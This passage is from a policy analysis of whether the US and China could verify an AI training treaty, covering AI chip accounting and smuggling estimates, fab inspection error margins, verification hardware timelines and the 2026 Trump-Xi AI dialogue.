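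Outsiders are unlikely to estimate a whole country's chips to within 5 percent when its government may be hiding some from them. CoreWeave is easier to estimate because it is a public company that does little except rent out AI chips. It told investors how many chips it had at the end of 2024 and has since reported its power capacity every quarter. From this, Epoch estimates that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 811,000 to 866,000. The bottom of that range is still almost 5 percent below the central estimate.

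### How chips escape the accounts

The 1.12 million figure leaves out smuggled chips. It also depends on estimates of Huawei's production, because Huawei does not publish the records inspectors would want.

| Route | Recent estimate | What outside suppliers know | What they do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling of finished chips | 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 | How many chips they sold, and to whom | Where the chips went next |
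| Processors made through an intermediary | About $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 | How many wafers they made | Who the real customer was |
| Stockpiled or smuggled memory | Enough for 510,000 Huawei chips in 2026 | How much memory they sold | How much is left, and who has it |
| Chinese processors with Chinese memory | 990,000 Huawei chips in 2026 | Which tools they sold to Chinese fabs | How many chips came out |

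Smuggling can make the count for China badly wrong without changing the world total. Nvidia received payment for the smuggled chips, so Epoch's total of 20.2 million already includes them. Epoch thinks most of them passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies, which would put them in the "other" category. If so, its central estimate for smuggling, 660,000, is about a fifth of that category.

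Epoch AI estimates smuggling in two ways. The first starts with indictments and news reports, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of missing or diverted chips. Epoch adjusts this figure for allegations that may be false and for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of the total, with 25 percent as the middle estimate, and arrives at about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, which gives about 700,000.

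The two results are encouragingly close, but both depend on guesses about what investigators and reporters have missed. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of the computing power in the first method's list, and much of the evidence for them is still only allegation. Epoch's 90 percent range for the total runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is 1.31 million wide, which is more than the whole 1.12 million attributed to China and about 23 times the 56,000 left by a 5 percent error.

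The Megaspeed case is chip accounting on a small scale. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites, a difference of about 50,000 chips, or roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents. Comparing import records with an inventory revealed the gap, but not whether the missing chips had gone to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. C4ADS examined only six months of government records and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips.

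Customs records can reveal a similar gap between countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The larger figure came from China's customs service, which might stop publishing it if inspectors began to rely on it.

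When a buyer orders chips through an intermediary, the supplier can count the chips correctly and still not know who the real customer is. CNAS (2025) noted that TSMC was under investigation over chips it had made for Huawei. TSMC knew how many wafers it had made for the company that was secretly buying for Huawei. A production registry would have included those wafers from the start, but inspectors would still have had to discover who was behind the order.

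Old records matter because chips can be made from stockpiled parts. Epoch AI thinks the memory in Huawei's 2026 Ascend 910Cs entered China in 2025 or earlier, so someone who looked only at memory exports from 2026 would not expect those chips to exist. The accounts would therefore have to go back several years and include memory and unfinished processors as well as finished chips.

Allied suppliers are better able to reconstruct China's past production than to monitor its future production. Sales records from TSMC and the Korean memory makers could help inspectors estimate how many 910Cs are in the opening stock. But most of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese memory, and Huawei now depends much more on SMIC for processors. As Chinese firms replace foreign suppliers, fewer of the necessary records will be in Taiwan and South Korea.

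### What would access to Chinese fabs add?

Inspectors without access to SMIC could estimate its output from the machines it has bought. ASML knows which machines it sold, and engineers can estimate how many wafers each can process. But SMIC uses the same equipment for phone chips, and outsiders do not know what share of its AI processors work.

Suppose SMIC processes 10,000 wafers, each with room for 140 Ascend processors. Huawei gets 350,000 usable processors if 25 percent work and 630,000 if 45 percent do. Each chip uses two processors, so that is enough for 175,000 or 315,000 chips, a difference of 140,000 even when the number of wafers is known exactly.

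Published estimates show a similar spread. McGuire's central estimate for Huawei's 2026 output was 1 million chips, while Epoch now expects 1.5 million. At Epoch's figure for the average performance of a Huawei chip, the difference is about 295,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times the 56,000.

Inspectors inside the fabs could count the wafers, watch the tests that separate working processors from faulty ones, and compare the results with memory deliveries and packaging records. The next table uses the same invented accounts as before, with their unexplained gap of 60,000. The margins of error are also invented, and exports are assumed to be known exactly.

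| Entry | Supplier records alone | With access to Chinese fabs | With access to fabs and data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 50,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Chinese production | 80,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Imports | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Scrapped chips | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| **Combined margin of error** | **96,000** | **53,000** | **19,000** |

The combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squared individual margins, the usual method when errors are independent. With supplier records alone, a gap of 60,000 is well within the margin, so an accusation of cheating would be hard to defend. Access to the fabs brings the margin just below the gap. The gap clearly needs an explanation only after inspectors have also counted the chips in data centres.

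A cheating government could understate several entries at once, so the errors may not be independent. If all the errors pointed the same way, the margins would be 155,000, 79,000 and 33,000. Even with full access, several clusters of 5,000 could go undetected.

Fab access becomes more valuable each year because mistakes in counting production can recur annually, while a mistake in counting the opening stock happens once and the chips involved gradually age. If a state hid 80,000 new chips a year, it would have 400,000 after five years. If it could hide only 4,000 a year, it would have at most 20,000.

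Cross-checking records would be less reassuring in China than in the allied supply chain, though. TSMC, SK Hynix and Nvidia answer to three different governments, so it would be hard for them to falsify matching records, but Beijing could order SMIC, CXMT and Huawei to coordinate false records. Inspectors would therefore need to visit the Chinese factories more than once a year.

A complete ban on making new AI chips would simplify accounting for chips, since production would be zero. The treaty notes on the book's website discuss this as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. A ban would still require some monitoring of the fabs to confirm that they had closed or were making only other kinds of chips.

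### China would need to count American chips too

In a mutual agreement, the same percentage error would leave far more American chips in doubt than Chinese ones. The five largest American owners have about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. A 5 percent error would be about 715,000, which is almost 13 times the 56,000 for China and nearly two-thirds of everything Epoch attributes to China. Beijing could therefore reasonably demand a more precise count of American chips than Washington would need of Chinese ones.

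Concentrated supply could help China find undeclared American chips. TSMC makes the processors for most American AI chips, so Chinese inspectors could learn a lot from its production records and those of three memory makers. But they would have to trust the records or visit the factories, and Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have to agree. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, which would make even the terms of a visit to TSMC contentious.

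Chip accounting is practicable because both sides have few advanced fabs, whether or not the United States controls them. Inspectors could account for a few SMIC fabs as easily as a few TSMC fabs if they could enter both. The United States and its allies can open their own factories and share their sales records without China's consent, which would reduce the uncertainty about chips made with foreign parts. For chips made in China from Chinese parts, inspectors would need the records of SMIC, CXMT, XMC and the packaging firms, and only the Chinese government can give them access.

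## Did the conditions for a verification window ever hold together?

A verification window for a treaty on AI training exists only when supply leverage is still useful, verification methods are ready, and governments on both sides are willing to admit inspectors. These conditions have not held together at any time since the United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022. Leverage was strongest in the first two years, when the methods barely existed. Engineers have since started testing the first systems, but Beijing has become less interested in American chips, and neither government has offered to open its data centres.

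The claim that no window existed is therefore correct for a treaty on training, but it is less convincing for two narrower uses of concentrated supply: counting chips and requiring features in new ones.

### The record since 2022

The criterion for the methods in the table is whether they could verify a limit on training. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is the source for the 2024 talks and the May 2026 announcement, and Ansari is the source for the American reporting order.

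| Period | Useful supply leverage | Methods ready for use | Both governments willing to be inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Strong: Nvidia has about 95 percent of China's AI chip market before the controls | No: the new H100 counts its operations, but firmware can reach the counters | No: Washington wants "as large of a lead as possible" |
| 2023 | Strong: new rules cover the A800 and H800, leaving China with the weaker H20 | No: Washington orders developers to report large training runs but cannot check the figures | No: China's new AI initiative condemns coercive measures over supply |
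| 2024 | Strong but leaking: Chinese firms stockpile more than 10 million foreign memory stacks | No: most methods still need years of research | No: officials talk in Geneva, and the two presidents affirm human control over nuclear weapons |
| 2025 | Contested: Beijing discourages purchases of the H20 and restricts rare earths | No: Harack and colleagues think data-centre verification needs years of work | No: Washington revokes its reporting order, and the Geneva talks lapse |
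| January to June 2026 | Weaker: Nvidia sells 34 percent of the AI chips for Chinese data centres and Huawei 28 percent | No: the hardware features a treaty most needs lack working prototypes | No: Beijing announces an AI dialogue, and Washington issues no matching statement |
| July to early December 2026 | Weaker: about 600,000 H200s sit in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval | Pilots only: engineers test equipment on a few racks of chips | No: the governments agree to talk and to report incidents, without inspections |

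Leverage was supposed to change the last column, but that column never changes, and there was no window. However, Washington never offered chips in return for inspections, so the record cannot show whether such an offer would have opened one.

The middle column would look better for a less ambitious rule. Harack and colleagues find that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware. Verifying a duty to declare large data centres, for example, would rely mainly on satellites and trade records. For that rule, useful leverage and usable methods probably overlapped for several years, and only the willingness to sign was missing.

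### How long would the methods take to build?

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop meters and similar features inside AI chips. The chips would then need another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If the firms had started in October 2022, the first metered chips would have appeared between April 2024 and October 2026, and wide coverage would have come between April 2028 and October 2030. If they started in January 2027, wide coverage would come between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

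Even wide coverage might not be enough. If the world's stock of computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a meter, chips without meters would supply only about 6 percent of the total after four years. But the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to China would still exist, apart from any that had worn out. At the speed assumed earlier, they could perform 10^27 operations in about 26 days. Inspectors would have to find the old chips or persuade their owners to give them up.

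Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, mostly because their main scheme uses simple devices fitted inside data centres and a neutral site for checking records, so inspectors do not have to wait for owners to replace their chips. They think states could verify rules about AI work in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort, though elsewhere in the same work they allow five.

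This faster route needs political agreement from the start, earlier than the slower one would, because nobody can fit a recording device to the cables of a Chinese data centre without consent.

How secure the hardware must be also affects the timetable. Ansari argues that verification hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. A government with a specialised laboratory could alter one chip, but altering thousands individually would be implausibly expensive. If negotiators accept this standard, engineers may finish sooner. The standard does less to protect against a back door added during design or manufacture, because the whole production run would contain it.

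Both timetables begin when serious work does, and the work so far has been small in scale. Amodo, the firm building a pilot on one rack of H200s, says developers of these tools need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most. A tool that shows that a data centre is only running finished models may be useless for showing that a training run followed an agreed plan. No government has yet chosen a rule to verify, so engineers can build general equipment but cannot finish a system.

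### What did the two governments agree in 2026?

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries as of mid-2026. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

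#### May: the Beijing summit

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue but gave no time frame, and the United States issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The leaders also agreed to set up a Board of Trade to negotiate over "non-sensitive goods". CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* concludes that this limit appears to leave advanced chips, AI and export controls "outside the room". The most obvious forum for trading chips for inspections would therefore cover neither.

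#### July: the developers' appeal

On 28 July, leading figures from the AI developers asked the US government for tools to pace "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the research. The appeal matters because these companies own or rent the data centres that inspectors would enter, and because Barnett had expected AI companies to lobby against restraint. As Amodo describes it, though, they asked for technology and did not offer foreign inspectors access to the companies' sites. Only governments could make the agreement that inspectors would be checking.

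The US government does not yet have compulsory access itself. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give officials up to 30 days with their most capable models before release, but Asia Society notes that participation is voluntary. A president who wanted to admit Chinese inspectors would probably need new powers over American companies first.

#### September: the Washington summit

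Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. Both governments announced an AI dialogue, which the White House calls a "Super Intelligence" dialogue because Trump dislikes the term artificial intelligence. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government expected it "in November 2026", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

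*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Through an incident channel, a government reports only what it chooses to, and the other government has no means of checking.

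#### November: Shenzhen and the missing dialogue

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, neither government had announced a date for the November exchange, and China's public summary did not mention model testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not explained who would staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert.

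The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November, the day the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xinhua's account reports no result from the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held a separate session or treated the summit as the dialogue.

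Bessent named one agreement on AI, that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called it "very important". Compliance would be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to verifying detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons, because inspectors would need to examine some of a state's most sensitive equipment. The promise resembles the one made in Lima, and both governments could make it without revealing anything.

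None of these summits, agreements or appeals included inspection of a data centre, though the talks could still lead to inspections. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce exchanges between technical experts and limited measures on shared risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than a single arms-control treaty. It also warns that in both countries, technical expertise and authority are often held by different people. Leaders who agree to cooperate may therefore find that no agency can carry out what they promised. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

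### Three different windows

People who say a window is closing may have different uses of concentrated supply in mind, and the argument for haste is stronger for some uses than for others.

| Window | Was it ever open? | Did it need China's consent? | What would close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining with chips** | Possibly from October 2022 to mid-2025, but nobody made an offer | Yes, and American consent too | Better Chinese chips, sales without inspections, or Beijing's refusal to import |
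| **Requiring features in new chips** | Partly, for location checks on some Nvidia chips | Not to build them, but China has to admit the chips and trust a treaty's meters | Chinese buyers switching to Huawei, or bans that keep the chips out of China |
| **Counting chips** | Yes, for chips and parts made in allied countries | Only for production and stocks in China | Chinese production replacing foreign supply, lost records, or secret fabs |

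#### Bargaining with chips

An offer would have been worth most to Beijing after the first export controls and before August 2025, when Beijing began discouraging purchases of the H20. Chinese companies wanted American chips badly enough to stockpile and smuggle them, and domestic substitutes were weaker. But Washington was using the controls to stay ahead of China. To make the offer, it would have had to reverse that policy and admit Chinese inspectors, with no good way to protect American secrets from them.

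The chance has probably shrunk since then, but it may not be gone. Bessent described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for the H200, which AsiaOne reports is still the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence. But orders are low partly because Beijing limits buyers. Washington has not tested those limits by offering a much better chip.

#### Requiring features in new chips

The conditions for this window have not held at the same time. When China could buy large numbers of Nvidia's leading chips, those chips had no features suitable for verification. Nvidia's location software now works on its Blackwell chips, but China cannot legally buy them.

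The conflict between denying chips and monitoring them may get worse. Each leading chip that Washington keeps out of China is one that cannot be monitored there, and Chinese companies have more reason to build clusters from Huawei chips. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. The model concerns export controls in general, so it cannot show how many H200s to sell, but it suggests that a government that denies as many chips as possible now cannot expect to keep the same influence over chips later.

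The features remain useful in countries that import nearly all their advanced chips. There, the window could stay open as long as buyers prefer Nvidia to Huawei.

#### Counting chips

Suppliers have had records of their production and sales throughout this period, so the US, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could have combined them at any time. These governments could still do so without China's agreement.

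This is the clearest case of a window that existed, though it was for preparing a treaty, not verifying one. The window is closing as Chinese firms replace foreign suppliers, but it could reopen if Beijing admitted inspectors while China still had only a few advanced fabs.

Accurate counts will matter more if developers no longer need large clusters. Ansari cites work by Krys and colleagues reporting that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. These models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the leading ones.

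### Which will matter more, concentration or political will?

Belfield, whom Ansari quotes, thinks China's self-sufficiency in chips is "years if not decades away". Bessent also believes China is "probably many years behind", though he has a policy to defend. Ansari reports less agreement among researchers. Shrivastava thinks Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in important areas, while Cheung finds some Chinese chips approaching the performance of recent Western designs. Both could be right, because a company can improve its designs faster than its country can learn to build EUV machines.

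If concentration lasts for years, governments have more time to prepare, but it has already lasted more than four years under the controls without leading to an inspection. The case for putting political will first is that two determined governments could pay for research, open buildings to inspectors and order their companies to cooperate. A chip shortage does none of these things by itself. Attitudes can also change quickly, as the Soviet attitude to inspectors did between 1983 and 1987.

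But political will cannot make up all the lost time. Suppose both governments decide in January 2029 to verify a limit on training, and only then begin serious work. By Harack and colleagues' longer figure of five years, they would be ready in 2034. If they had begun in January 2027, they could be ready in 2032, three years after the decision. Early research would help whether or not the United States still controlled much of the chip supply.

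Political will also matters more than concentration in the chip industry, because without willing governments, nobody can use a concentrated industry to check Chinese or American training runs. Two willing governments could still inspect a dispersed industry, though at greater cost and with more uncertainty.

An accurate history of production would be the hardest thing to recover later. If Huawei makes 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and inspectors can later reconstruct that figure only to within 5 percent, their estimate could be off by as much as 50,000 for just one company in one year.
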